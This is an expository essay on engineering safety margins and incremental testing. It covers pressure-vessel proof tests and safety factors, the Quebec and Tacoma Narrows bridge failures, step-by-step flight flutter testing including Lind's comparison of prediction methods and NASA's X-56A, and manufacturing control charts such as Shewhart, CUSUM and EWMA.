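Calculations apply to the vessel as designed, so engineers check the vessel as built with a proof test, which loads it beyond its normal service pressure before it enters use. They fill it with water rather than steam because water hardly shrinks under pressure. If the wall splits, the pressure drops at once and the water floods out, whereas steam or gas would keep expanding and throw pieces of the vessel across the room. The test applies more stress than service does while removing most of the danger, so it is an example of the mild setting for a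 severe failure described in the first section.

Ward Vessel and Exchanger's *Allowable Stress* explains that modern designers may also load the steel to no more than two-thirds of its yield strength, the stress at which it begins to stretch permanently. A test at one and a half times the working pressure can therefore bring the wall up to its yield strength but not past it.

In May 1966 a 164-tonne steel drum with a wall 14 cm thick broke open during a pressure test at Cockenzie power station in Scotland. It had passed six earlier tests, and engineers had taken it to about 4,100 psi four times, but this time it failed at about 3,980 psi. A piece about five metres long came away, and nobody was seriously injured. A crack 33 cm long and 9 cm deep had been in the drum since it left the factory, where inspectors had checked the welds with magnetic particles and reported no defects.

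The test saved lives, because the drum would have exploded violently if it had failed with steam inside. But the six earlier successful tests had given false reassurance, and the drum would have entered service if it had passed the seventh. A proof test shows only that a vessel survived that load on that day, and a crack can grow a little with each test.

A relief valve protects the vessel afterwards. In its simplest form, a spring holds a disc against an opening in the boiler, and when the steam pushes harder than the spring, the disc lifts and steam escapes. For an opening of 2 square inches and a limit of 200 psi, the spring must press with 400 pounds. The opening must also be large enough to release steam as fast as the fire can make it, so the 1914 code set minimum capacities. However, a relief valve cannot prevent weakened metal from failing at ordinary pressure, as happened on steamboats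 whose boiler water ran low.

A safety valve may also fail to open, so adding protections makes a boiler safer only if someone checks that each one still works. At the New York Telephone Company in October 1962, an operator started a boiler with its steam outlet shut and reportedly went to lunch. A maintenance worker had accidentally unplugged the switch meant to shut the boiler off at high pressure, and neither of the two safety valves seems to have worked. The boiler crashed through two concrete walls into the cafeteria, killing 23 people and injuring 94.

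### Lowering the factor

The American safety factor for ordinary pressure vessels was 5 for much of the early twentieth century, then fell to 4 and, in 1999, to 3.5. Engineers dispute how the first reduction happened. In the usual account, ASME accepted 4 during the Second World War to save steel and later made the change permanent. In *ASME SEC VIII Div 1 & 2 Allowable stress criteria history*, a thread on an engineering forum, one engineer cited a wartime exception that also drew on boilers from the 1930s, whose owners could use a factor of 4 if they accepted yearly inspections. Another replied that 4 came from a rival code that ASME had issued with the oil industry in 1934, and that the two codes merged in the early 1950s.

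Both accounts may be partly true. ASME's *Standards and Certification Chronology* confirms that in 1942 a special committee revised the pressure ratings of pipe flanges to save steel for the war. In another forum thread, *1949 Code Allowables*, jharris3 reports that the allowable stress for one common steel was 13,750 psi in 1943, 11,000 in 1949 and 13,750 again in 1952, which matches safety factors of 4, 5 and 4. On either account, the change was based on experience with vessels that already had thinner walls, not on a new theory of how vessels burst.

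ASME gathered more evidence for the reduction to 3.5. The reports in Welding Research Council's *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (1998) reviewed burst tests, failure records, improvements in steel and welding, and other countries' codes, with particular attention to fatigue and fracture, according to its summary. Commercial pressure also played a part. Engineers on the forum say that American vessels had become much thicker than European ones, and that European codes allowed thinner walls but required more inspection. The reports' sponsor was a research group funded by manufacturers and users of pressure vessels, who had the best data and also stood to save money on steel.

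Designers who analyse the stresses in detail may use a lower safety factor. In 1968 ASME published alternative rules that lowered the factor on tensile strength from 4 to 3. Its committee believed this was safe because the required analysis would find the local stresses that the larger factor had covered. The factor in these rules fell to 2.4 in 2007, according to the forum, though ASME later restored 3.0 for one class of vessel.

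A more dangerous vessel can have a lower safety factor. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on design rules give a factor of 3 for nuclear components and 5 for heating boilers. The factor is lower for nuclear components because their makers must carry out many more quality checks, which leaves less uncertainty for it to cover.

The reduction to 3.5 applied to new vessels. Some owners of older vessels wanted to recalculate them with the higher allowable stresses, which would have justified a higher pressure or let them keep a corroded wall in service. The Indiana Boiler and Pressure Vessel Rules Board's *Stress Values* records that Indiana refused to allow this and reaffirmed its refusal in 2007. Part of the case for 3.5 was that steel, welding and inspection had improved since the 1950s, and a vessel built in 1955 had not benefited from those improvements.

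### Quebec and Tacoma Narrows

A safety factor protects against the kind of failure that the engineer calculated. During the Second World War, shipyards built Liberty cargo ships with welded hulls. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC 2006) recounts that some of them broke up in conditions that would not have threatened older riveted ships. Thicker plates would not necessarily have helped, because the problem was cracks running through the steel. Bridge engineers made similar mistakes when they built longer and lighter spans than any before.

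The Quebec Bridge was to cross the St Lawrence River with a span of 1,800 feet, the longest of any cantilever bridge in the world. In a cantilever bridge, arms reach out from the piers on either side and support a section in the middle. In 1907 the steel struts near one of the piers buckled during construction and the bridge fell, killing 74 workers, according to the Geophysical Institute at the University of Alaska. A strut in compression can buckle, bowing sideways and folding up, under a load well below what would crush the steel. How easily it buckles depends on how slender it is and how firmly its parts are joined.

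The designers had also underestimated the bridge's weight, because they did not properly recalculate it after lengthening the span from the originally planned 1,600 feet. Most of the load on a long bridge is its own weight, so this error affected nearly the whole load. Strengthening the struts with more steel adds to that weight. Galileo's argument about size applies to steel trusses as well as beams, so the stress from the bridge's own weight would have risen by an eighth even if the designers had scaled every part in proportion.

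A larger safety factor might have saved the Quebec Bridge, but it would not have saved the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, a suspension bridge with an unusually light and narrow deck. Brady (2013), in *The 30 year failure cycle*, gives its span as 72 times its width, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge in New York. Each foot of deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds, compared with 31,000 pounds at the George Washington. In November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, wind made the deck oscillate until it tore apart.

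The investigators found that Leon Moisseiff, the designer, had followed the accepted practice of the time, which was to treat wind as a steady sideways push and make the bridge strong enough to resist it. But wind can also make the deck oscillate. When the deck twists, the air pushes on it differently, and above a certain wind speed the moving deck gains more energy from the wind in each cycle than it loses to friction. Each swing is then larger than the one before, however strong the steel is. Aircraft wings can fail in a related way, called flutter. Engineers can prevent the oscillation by making the deck stiffer or changing its shape, but a strength calculation does not show whether a bridge needs either change.

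Earlier engineers had known about this danger. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, and John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, added deep trusses and extra cables to keep the deck still. The precautions worked so well that designers forgot what they were for and gradually left them out. There were also fresh warnings from the Golden Gate Bridge, whose deck moved in the wind, and the Thousand Islands Bridge, which had potentially destructive oscillations. The engineers who rebuilt the Tacoma Narrows Bridge gave it stiffening trusses.

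### Sibly and Walker's pattern

In 1977 the British engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents that closely examined five kinds of bridge failure. Besides Quebec and Tacoma Narrows, these were the Dee Bridge in England (1847), the Tay Bridge in Scotland (1879) and several box girder bridges, made of hollow steel boxes, that collapsed around 1970. Each design was an accepted one with the strength that the usual method required, but the engineers had introduced what Sibly and Walker called "a new type of behaviour" without realising it.

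As Brady reports their explanation, some effect is too small to matter in the early examples of a design, and designers leave it out of their calculations or forget it. The bridges succeed, so engineers build longer and lighter ones, until the neglected effect is large enough to cause a collapse. The thin steel plates of the box girders, for example, were slightly uneven and had stresses locked in from welding. These flaws mattered little in smaller bridges but made the plates buckle in longer ones.

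This account gives engineers a practical task, writing down the assumptions behind a design method and the range of sizes for which it has worked. Other work on failures supports the account. The Happy Pontist's *Failed Bridges* (2010) discusses a collection of cases by the German engineer Joachim Scheer, who found hardly any modern collapse that more detailed calculation would have prevented. The usual cause was recklessness or a possibility that no one had considered. *Case histories and the study of structural failures* adds that engineers seem to have paid least attention to old failures when technology was changing fastest, as it did in bridge building between the 1840s and the 1930s.

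Sibly and Walker also noticed that the failures came about 30 years apart, at intervals of 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. This pattern has attracted more attention than their explanation of the failures. They suggested that 30 years might be long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with the next, but they offered the pattern as a point for discussion, not a serious finding.

The gaps look too regular for chance, but Sibly and Walker picked their examples from 143 accidents, and anyone with that many to choose from can find some that are evenly spaced. If the three middle collapses had fallen at random between 1847 and 1970, the probability of every gap being at least 28 years would be less than one in a thousand, but this calculation assumes that nobody chose the dates.

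Predictions are a fairer test of the cycle. Henry Petroski, an American engineer who wrote about failure, expected the next collapse around 2000, and in the 1990s he thought it would be a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to the towers. Several such bridges had vibrated unexpectedly, but none collapsed. American Scientist's *Past and Future Failures* (2004) extended the cycle to footbridges instead. London's Millennium Bridge and a new footbridge in Paris had swayed sideways under pedestrians around 2000. Both are good examples of a neglected effect that grew with the span, but neither bridge collapsed.

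When a highway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, Petroski told Discover that the collapse might still fall within the range his theory predicted. He later decided that it didn't fit, because the steel plates joining the bridge's beams had been too thin. It is difficult to disprove a theory if a wobble can be counted as a failure and a fatal collapse can be left out. There is much stronger evidence that engineers overextend successful designs than that they do so on a timetable.

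### Separate factors for load and strength

A single safety factor applies the same margin to all uncertainties. Engineers can calculate the weight of a concrete floor quite accurately, but they know much less about how many people will stand on it. Two beams with the same factor can therefore have very different chances of failing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a beam's strength averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the load averages 60, which gives a factor of 1.67. If the load's standard deviation is 6, the load exceeds the strength in about one case in 3,300. If the load's standard deviation is 12, the load exceeds the strength in about one case in 190.

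Engineers summarise this risk with a reliability index, the average gap between strength and load divided by the standard deviation of the gap:

β = (*R* − *Q*) / √(σ*R*² + σ*Q*²)

Here *R* and *Q* are the average strength and load, and σ*R* and σ*Q* are their standard deviations. The index is 3.4 for the beam with the steadier load and 2.6 for the other.

In the second half of the twentieth century code writers began to replace the single factor with several partial factors, one for each main source of uncertainty. *A history of the safety factors* (2011) follows this change in British building codes. In the American rules for steel buildings, a designer multiplies the weight of the structure, *D*, by 1.2 and the load from people and furniture, *L*, by 1.6. For a beam in bending, the calculated strength, multiplied by 0.9, must be at least as large as the total:

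0.9 × strength ≥ 1.2*D* + 1.6*L*

The code writers calibrated these numbers to past practice rather than deriving them from an ideal level of safety. They estimated the reliability of structures that met the old rules, chose typical values as targets, and adjusted the factors so that an ordinary new design would be about as reliable. For a beam whose load from people is three times its own weight, the new rule requires a strength of (1.2 + 4.8) / 0.9 = 6.67 times the weight. The total load is 4 times the weight, so the overall factor is 1.67, the same as under the old American rule. For a beam whose own weight is three times the load from people, the overall factor drops to 1.44, because designers can predict a beam's weight more accurately than the load it will carry.

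Calibration lets code writers keep a level of safety that experience has shown to be acceptable without having to explain exactly why it is enough, but it also carries over the limits of that experience. The reliability index covers only the kinds of failure for which the designer has a formula, and its estimates of variation in strength and load come from structures already built. For example, a designer in 1940 could have calculated a high reliability index for the Tacoma Narrows deck under a steady wind, but that index would not have covered the wind-induced oscillation that destroyed the bridge.

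## Flight testing for flutter: expanding the speed range in steps

Aircraft wings and tails can break up through flutter, a wind-driven oscillation like the one that destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. Engineers can calculate roughly when flutter will begin, but they don't trust the calculation enough to skip flight tests. Pilots fly a new design a little faster at each test point, and engineers check how close it is to fluttering before clearing the next step. This progression from mild to severe conditions is called the build-up approach. The speeds and altitudes shown to be safe form the aircraft's envelope.

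### Flutter and damping

A wing can vibrate in several ways, called modes, each with its own frequency. In one mode it bends up and down, and in another it twists. At low speeds the air resists these movements and the vibrations die away. At higher speeds the air can couple two modes. The twisting then changes the lift in time with the bending, so the air pushes the wing in the direction it is already moving. Above a speed called the flutter speed, the vibration grows as it did on the bridge, often until the structure breaks. Fast aircraft are the most susceptible, but *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) notes that home-built aircraft have fluttered at 55 miles per hour.

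Damping describes how quickly a vibration dies away. If the damping ratio is a small number ζ, each swing is about e^(−2πζ) times as large as the one before. At a ratio of 0.04, each swing is 22% smaller. At zero, the swings stay the same size, which marks the start of flutter. At −0.02, each swing is 13% larger, and the vibration doubles in five or six cycles.

A small wing that vibrates 16 times a second would double its swing in about a third of a second. The crew of a large aircraft would have a little longer. Boeing's Bartley reported in *Flight Flutter Testing of Multi-Jet Aircraft* (1958) that the B-52 bomber's least damped mode vibrated about 160 times a minute, and at that frequency the same growth would take two seconds.

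### From the ground to the edge of the envelope

Before the first flight, engineers shake the aircraft on the ground to measure the frequency and shape of each vibration mode. They combine the results with calculations and wind-tunnel tests to estimate the flutter speed, and choose a first test speed well below it. According to Stoliker's *Introduction to Flight Test Engineering* (1995), a NATO handbook, they usually begin the flights at high altitude, where the thinner air exerts less pressure on the aircraft.

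At each test point the pilot holds the speed steady while something shakes the aircraft. The simplest method is a sharp kick of the rudder or another control surface, which can excite vibration modes of up to about 10 cycles a second. Some aircraft carry a small vane on the wingtip that swings at a gradually changing frequency. Others have carried moving weights, or small rockets that fire for about a fiftieth of a second. On the B-52, control kicks alone took about three minutes at each test point and excited two or three modes. Adding a wingtip vane raised the time to about 15 minutes and the number of modes to eight or nine.

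Sensors on the aircraft record how the vibrations die away, and a radio telemetry link sends the readings to engineers on the ground. The engineers work out the damping of each mode, plot it against speed and extend the curve to the next test point. If the curve shows enough damping there, they clear the pilot to accelerate. Boeing used steps of 5 to 20 knots on the B-52, and Stoliker's handbook recommends smaller steps near the expected flutter speed or when damping is falling quickly.

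The handbook also sets out when to stop. The damping coefficient, which is about twice the damping ratio, must not fall below 3%. At that limit, each swing is 9% smaller than the last. If damping falls faster than expected, the team must take smaller steps or end the test. A vibration that becomes smoother and more regular calls for extreme caution, because flutter may be close. If the measurements differ significantly from the predictions, the team stops until somebody can explain why. The test pilot can halt the tests at any time, and the test plan must name who else has that authority.

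After the tests, a margin remains between the flutter speed and the permitted speed. The American military specification that the handbook follows requires freedom from flutter up to 1.15 times the design limit speed, so an aircraft that would flutter at 460 knots can have a limit of at most 400. Because air pressure on the wings grows with the square of speed, a 15% margin in speed is a margin of about 32% in pressure. According to Tech Briefs, a NASA technology magazine, engineers once set the edge of the envelope essentially by flight testing alone. They placed it either at the highest speed the engines could reach or 15% short of the point where damping trends suggested that flutter might be near.

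All this takes many flights. The F-14 fighter needed 489 sweeps through the range of frequencies for the basic aircraft alone. Fuel in the wings changes how they vibrate, so Boeing tested 28 arrangements of fuel on B-52s with one size of external tank.

### Von Schlippe's method

In the early years of aviation, a pilot flew a new aircraft to its top speed to find out whether it would hold together. The German engineer von Schlippe ran the first formal flutter test in 1935. He used a rotating off-centre weight to shake the aircraft at its natural frequencies at progressively higher speeds, and plotted the size of the vibration against speed.

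When a force of constant amplitude shakes a structure at its natural frequency, the vibration's amplitude is inversely proportional to the damping. If damping falls from 4% to 2%, the vibration doubles, and at 1% it doubles again. The curve on von Schlippe's plot therefore climbed steeply near the flutter speed, where in theory it became infinite, so the clearest warning came just before the failure.

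German engineers used the method successfully on several aircraft until 1938, when a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed during flight tests. Kehoe writes that the probable causes were inadequate equipment for shaking the aircraft and for measuring and recording its response. German engineers also found that a badly placed shaker could produce too little response to reveal the onset of flutter. In 1941 American engineers tried the method on a Cessna AT-8 and narrowly avoided destructive flutter.

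Boeing's engineers later plotted much the same information inverted, as the force needed to produce a given size of vibration. This force falls towards zero as the aircraft approaches flutter, and a curve is easier to extend to zero than to infinity.

### Why the test is still dangerous

By 1995 telemetry, better shakers and computers had improved every part of von Schlippe's method, but Kehoe still considered the test hazardous. The aircraft has to fly close to its flutter speed before engineers can detect the danger, and they cannot accurately extrapolate damping from lower speeds. An aircraft can also go from stable to unstable within a few knots, which may be less than the gap between two test points. Kehoe thought the most critical moment was the acceleration from one point to the next, because the engineers could then rely only on raw traces and experience.

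The method gives good warning when damping falls gradually. During tests of a KC-135 tanker with upturned wingtips, two modes at 2.6 and 3.0 cycles a second coupled as the speed rose, and their damping declined until the team judged it unsafe to continue. In another test, an F-16 fighter carried external loads that caused oscillations of only limited size, so the pilot could safely continue until the damping reached zero. A straight line through the earlier measurements had closely predicted the speed at which this happened. Kehoe doubted that the method would catch a sudden drop in damping between two test points.

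An aircraft can flutter at a speed it has already passed safely. In the 1950s, engineers tested a tail fin by kicking the rudder to excite it, and it did not flutter. When they used small rockets instead, the fin fluttered at a speed 5 knots lower. *Flight flutter testing using pulse techniques* (Stringham and Lenk, 1958), which Kehoe cites for this case, reports that an incident of this kind led engineers to use control kicks and explosive charges routinely whenever they increased speed.

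The rudder kicks may have barely moved the critical mode, or the fin may have been stable in small movements and unstable in larger ones. In either case, the earlier flight had shown only that the fin was safe when shaken gently, because the engineers had raised the speed without raising the strength of the disturbance. The same thing happened in 1986 to a small aircraft, the Transavia PL12. It passed a test that used control kicks and ordinary turbulence, then suffered violent oscillations of its rudder and tail boom when a pilot flew it in rough weather.

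The risk of structural failure tends to rise as testing proceeds. In *Best Practices for Training the Structures Flight Test Engineer*, Hashii and Thompson looked at 26 flight-test accidents that killed someone, destroyed an aircraft or cost at least $2 million. None of those with a structural cause happened within the first 40 flights. Yet teams tend to train hardest for the first flight, and many of those people have left by the time the aircraft reaches the edge of its flight envelope.

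It is hard to say how often the build-up approach fails. Flutter has continued to occur, for example in the tail fins of the F-117 stealth fighter and the Navy's E-6, but a list of incidents leaves out the aircraft that engineers tested and flew without trouble. Boeing accumulated about 250 hours of flutter testing on the B-52, the KC-135 and the 707 prototype, and Bartley considered the techniques an adequate safeguard. But the method works best on aircraft that lose damping well before they flutter, and wind-tunnel tests had already shown that these aircraft would.

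### Lind's comparison

Engineers have several methods for predicting flutter speed from measurements at lower speeds, but they rarely find out how accurate the methods are, because test flights normally stop before flutter begins. Lind (2003), in *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods*, compared five methods using data from a wing that NASA deliberately flew until it broke.

The wing was 1.5 feet long and weighed 2.66 pounds. Its builders made it from fibreglass, foam and carbon fibre, with no metal, so that the wreckage would be less dangerous. An F-15 fighter carried it on a fixture attached to the fuselage. Six patches of a material that changes shape under voltage shook the wing, and accelerometers and strain gauges measured its response. At each test point the team recorded the wing's response to turbulence for 30 seconds and to the patches for 60 seconds, and then the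 pilot accelerated to the next point.

Over four flights, the team collected data at 21 test points between half and about four-fifths of the speed of sound. On the last flight, at 10,000 feet, the wing fluttered and broke up at an equivalent airspeed of about 460 knots (the speed at sea level that would produce the same air pressure on the wing).

Four of the methods used only the flight data:

- Damping extrapolation fits a curve to damping against speed and finds where it reaches zero.
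- The envelope function looks at how the vibration after a sharp knock is spread over time. At flutter the vibration no longer dies away, so its midpoint lies halfway through the recording.
- The Zimmerman–Weissenburger margin combines the frequencies and decay rates of two modes into one number, which reaches zero at flutter.
- The autoregressive method calculates a similar number from the wing's response to turbulence.

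The fifth method, the flutterometer, also uses a theoretical model of the wing. It compares the model's predictions with the flight data and adds enough uncertainty to the model to cover the differences. It then calculates the lowest speed at which a wing within that range of uncertainty could flutter.

Below about 350 knots, the predictions from data alone varied widely, and at some test points they gave no possible speed. Above 350 knots, all four converged on 460 knots, and damping extrapolation and the Zimmerman–Weissenburger margin were particularly accurate. The flutterometer's prediction was below the true flutter speed from the first test point. It fell slightly after that and then did not change, so it remained safe but never became more accurate.

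Lind gives two reasons for the poor early predictions. First, the patches often failed to excite the bending mode enough at low speeds, and only 15 of the 21 test points gave a usable estimate of its damping. Second, damping showed no trend towards flutter until the wing was close to 350 knots, about three-quarters of its flutter speed. The frequencies of the bending and twisting modes were also expected to move together, but they did so only very close to flutter, if at all.

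Extrapolation can go badly wrong when the damping shows no downward trend, as an invented example shows. Suppose the damping is 3.0% at 200 knots, 3.2% at 250 and 3.3% at 300. A quadratic curve through these points reaches zero at 732 knots. If the last measurement had been 3.2%, the curve would reach zero at 559 knots. If it had been 3.4%, the three points would lie on a rising line, which reaches zero only at a negative speed. An error of 0.1 percentage points in one measurement can therefore move the predicted flutter speed by 173 knots or leave no prediction at all.

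Lind's results include errors like these. When he predicted the flutter speed separately for each Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound), three of the data-only methods gave no valid answer at Mach 0.65. The fourth predicted 2,867 feet per second, but the true speed was probably about 749. At Mach 0.80, close to where the wing broke up, all five methods predicted between 852 and 886 feet per second, and the true speed was 871.

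In this comparison, the flutterometer's predictions were only 1 to 2% too low at every Mach number. But the team observed flutter only near Mach 0.8, so the "true" speeds at lower Mach numbers also came from modelling, and close agreement there is weak evidence. The result near Mach 0.8 is stronger evidence, because the method used data from far below the measured flutter speed and still gave a safe estimate of it.

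In the experiment, an engineer watching only the damping below 350 knots would have seen nothing wrong. More test points at those speeds would not have helped, because the trend had not yet begun. A model can include how the air will couple the modes at higher speeds, which those measurements leave out. Without a model, the engineer has to keep increasing the speed towards flutter to learn where it starts, and depends on the warning coming early enough to stop.

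This wing showed the first sign of trouble 110 knots before it failed, which is enough for eleven steps of 10 knots. The experiment involved only one small wing, though, and another aircraft might give a shorter warning. Lind recommends starting with the flutterometer and relying more on the data-only methods as the aircraft nears the predicted speed.

Models can also be wrong. In the theoretical model of Lind's wing, small changes in mass distribution greatly changed the predicted flutter speed. In the B-52 tests, one mode had less damping at high speed than the wind-tunnel model had suggested. Boeing's engineers measured the aircraft again and found that the engine struts in the model had the wrong stiffness. When they corrected this, the model and the aircraft agreed well. Bartley explains that Boeing flew only at speeds that a wind tunnel or calculation had already cleared, and used flight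 tests to check those predictions. The engineers could therefore use flight measurements to find errors in the model even when the aircraft was far from flutter.

### Flying past the flutter speed

The X-56A, an uncrewed NASA research aircraft, has gone faster than its flutter speed and landed safely. It is a flying wing with a 28-foot span, and its wings are so flexible that flutter begins within its normal range of speeds. As the aircraft speeds up, the pitching of its body couples with the bending of its wings. A computer measures this motion and moves the control surfaces to counter it.

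*Flying Beyond Flutter with the X-56A Aircraft* (Schaefer, Suh and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2018 and 2019 tests. Over 31 flights, the team raised the speed from 60 to 120 knots in 10-knot steps, switching to 5-knot steps within 10 knots of the predicted flutter speed. At each new speed, they gave the outer control surfaces a quick jolt and went faster only if the damping ratio with the computer in control was above 0.04. They also checked how much the computer's commands could be wrong in strength or timing before the aircraft became unstable, and retuned the system if the margin was too small.

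Flutter began at 111 knots with little fuel on board and at 114 knots with a lot. The team predicted the flutter speed with the Zimmerman–Weissenburger margin. As in Lind's experiment, the early predictions were far off, but by the time the aircraft was 10 knots below the flutter speed, the prediction was within 1 knot.

To confirm that the aircraft would flutter without computer control, the team jolted the control surfaces and then froze them for a few oscillations before the computer took over again. They started below the flutter speed, with a freeze lasting only one oscillation. About 2 knots above the flutter speed, the motion was approaching the test limits by the third oscillation, so they did not repeat the freeze at higher speeds. Beyond that point, the aircraft's safety depended on a control system whose designers had a detailed theory of the flutter they were suppressing. Step-by-step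 testing could show that the system worked at each speed, but if it failed, the aircraft could return to a safe state only by slowing down.

NASA's X-56A was the second of two. Lockheed Martin had flown the first successfully with stiff wings but lost it on its first take-off with flexible ones. Whatever the cause, the build-up approach offers less protection at take-off than in the air, because a pilot cannot work up to take-off speed from slower flight. The X-56A is also least stable in pitch at take-off, because its tail then holds the most fuel.

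## Control charts in manufacturing: detecting drift

A factory manager wants a process to stay consistent as tools wear, materials vary and operators come and go, but may not know how each of these affects the product. Since the 1920s, factories have used control charts to decide when a change needs investigating. A control chart plots measurements in time order, with limits calculated from the process's past data.

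### Adjusting too often

Around 1920 Western Electric, which made telephone equipment for the Bell System, found that repeatedly correcting a process could make its output more variable, according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* (2008). Suppose a machine's output varies randomly around its target with a standard deviation of σ, and after every item the operator resets the machine by the exact amount that item missed. The next item then misses by its own random error minus the previous one. The variance of the difference between two independent errors is 2σ², so the standard deviation is 41% higher than if the operator had left the machine alone. But a machine with a worn tool does need correcting, so the company needed a way to tell random variation from a real change in the process.

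It gave the problem to Walter Shewhart, a physicist in its inspection department. On 16 May 1924 he sent his supervisor a memo of about a page with a sketch of the first control chart. The chart tracked the percentage of defective apparatus. Its purpose was "to indicate whether or not the product is satisfactory", according to the memo, which Hunter reproduces in *The First Control Chart*. *Some Comments on the History of Statistics in New Jersey* (1989) notes that Shewhart's department moved to the new Bell Telephone Laboratories only in January 1925, although people often place the chart's origin there.

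Shewhart separated two sources of variation in a process. Common causes, which he called chance causes, are the many small influences that are always present, such as slight differences in temperature or raw material. Assignable causes are disruptions, such as a broken tool or a bad delivery. When only common causes remain, the process is in statistical control, meaning that its variation stays within limits predicted from its past. Engineers can then reduce the variation further only by changing the process itself.

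### Building a chart

The textbook chapter *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* builds a chart from a science project by an eleven-year-old, Patrick Nolan, who wrote down when his school bus arrived. On 26 mornings it came this many minutes after eight:

| Mornings | Minutes after eight |
|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 15, 17, 18, 20, 21, 16, 17 |
| 8 to 14 | 18, 15.5, 16, 22, 28, 21.5, 16 |
| 15 to 21 | 17, 16, 18, 17, 19, 21, 27.5 |
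| 22 to 26 | 17.5, 21, 16, 18.75, 21.5 |

The average, 18.9 minutes, is the centre line. Readings on consecutive mornings differ by an average of 3.18 minutes, ignoring sign. For independent, normally distributed readings, this average difference is 1.128 times the standard deviation, so the estimated standard deviation is about 2.82 minutes. The control limits are three standard deviations either side of the centre line, at 10.4 and 27.4 minutes. Two mornings, at 28 and 27.5 minutes, are above the upper limit. Patrick had noted the causes, a broken door opener on the bus one day and a new driver on the other.

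The gaps between neighbouring readings give a better estimate of routine variation than the ordinary standard deviation of all 26 readings, which is 3.36. The two late mornings inflate that standard deviation so much that it would put the upper limit at 29.0, and neither late bus would exceed it. They also inflate the gaps somewhat. If Patrick drops the two explained mornings and recalculates, the limits tighten to 11.9 and 24.5, so a bus at 25 minutes past would be within the limits on his first chart but above the upper limit on his second.

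### Finding the cause

The chart showed Patrick only which mornings to ask about, and he knew why the bus was late because he had kept notes. In a manufacturing example from the same chapter, a factory measured the electrical resistance of coils in 25 samples of five, and four samples fell outside the control limits. Investigators traced three of them to poor materials from a new supplier, an oven that was too hot and the wrong die, but never explained the fourth.

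Quality Digest (2024) retells a case from Shewhart's 1931 book in which engineers tested a cheaper insulating material. They took 204 measurements in groups of four, and several points fell outside the limits. The engineers found and removed several causes, and a new series of measurements stayed within the limits. They then searched for further causes and found none. This supports Shewhart's advice not to investigate points inside the limits, but it is a single case that he chose.

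The chart works only if the readings are grouped sensibly. Quality Digest describes a plant that moulded sockets four at a time, one per cavity. The engineers first grouped the readings by cavity. They saw that one cavity made thicker sockets than the others, and that all four varied from hour to hour because wax was building up. They adjusted the cavities with shims and cleaned them more often, and the next chart was stable, with an average close to the target. If each group had contained one socket from every cavity, the differences between cavities would have counted as common variation, which would have widened the limits and could have hidden the hourly changes.

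### How long a shift stays hidden

In a stable process with normally distributed readings, a point has a 0.0027 chance of falling outside three-sigma limits, according to *What are Control Charts?*, a page in the handbook of NIST, the American standards agency. That works out to about one false alarm in every 370 points, so a plant that keeps 100 charts should expect a false alarm roughly once every four rounds of readings. Shewhart settled on three sigma because, in his experience, it roughly balanced the cost of searching for causes that didn't exist against the cost of missing real ones.

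Wide limits make small changes hard to detect. Suppose a process mean rises by one standard deviation, leaving the upper limit two standard deviations above it. Each reading then has a 0.0228 chance of exceeding that limit, so detecting the shift takes about 44 readings on average. About one in ten such shifts would still be undetected after 100 readings.

Averaging several readings makes a shift easier to detect. The average of four readings has half the standard deviation of a single reading, so a shift of one single-reading standard deviation moves the average by two of its own, to within one of the upper limit. Each sample of four then has a 0.159 chance of crossing that limit, and the chart detects the shift after about 6 samples, or 25 readings, on average. If an inspector takes one sample an hour, the factory makes off-target parts for about six hours. It can usually hold back and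 sort those parts, so the delay costs money but is rarely dangerous.

### Adding up small deviations

A Shewhart chart treats each point separately and ignores what the previous points looked like. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the deviations instead, in what engineers now call a cumulative sum or CUSUM chart. Let *y* be a reading's distance from the target in standard deviations. To watch for a rise, the engineer updates a running sum after each reading:

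*C*ᵢ = max(0, *C*ᵢ₋₁ + *y*ᵢ − 0.5)

A second sum detects downward drift. Subtracting 0.5 standard deviations at each step keeps ordinary variation from building up, and the engineer looks for a cause when either sum exceeds 5 standard deviations.

S. W. Roberts introduced the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart in 1959. It plots an average that gives recent readings more weight. With a weight of 0.2 on the newest reading *x*ᵢ, the average is *z*ᵢ = 0.2*x*ᵢ + 0.8*z*ᵢ₋₁.

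The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the charts on 15 simulated readings. The process has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5 for the first seven readings, then the mean jumps to about 56.5.

| Reading | Value | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2 | 0.00 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 56.2 | 0.74 | 49.7 |
| 3 | 51.2 | 0.49 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 60.7 | 2.13 | 52.1 |
| 5 | 45.2 | 0.67 | 50.7 |
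| 6 | 49.8 | 0.14 | 50.6 |
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.14 | 51.0 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.59 | 52.7 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 2.99 | 54.1 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 4.35 | 55.1 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 4.98 | 55.2 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 5.91 | 55.6 |
| 13 | 60.2 | 7.46 | 56.5 |
| 14 | 56.8 | 8.31 | 56.6 |
| 15 | 55.9 | 9.00 | 56.5 |

No reading reaches the Shewhart chart's upper limit of 65, and the highest reading, the fourth, came before the process shifted. The EWMA crosses its upper limit of 54.9 at reading 10, three readings after the shift. The CUSUM is just short of its limit of 5 at reading 11 and passes it at reading 12.

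An engineer can also estimate when the change began by counting back to when the CUSUM was last at zero, which narrows the search for a cause. In this example the estimate is too early, because the sum has been slightly above zero since reading 2.

One run of 15 readings could flatter any method. The chapter therefore also calculates how many readings each chart needs on average before a point crosses its limits:

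| Shift in the mean | Shewhart, single readings | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

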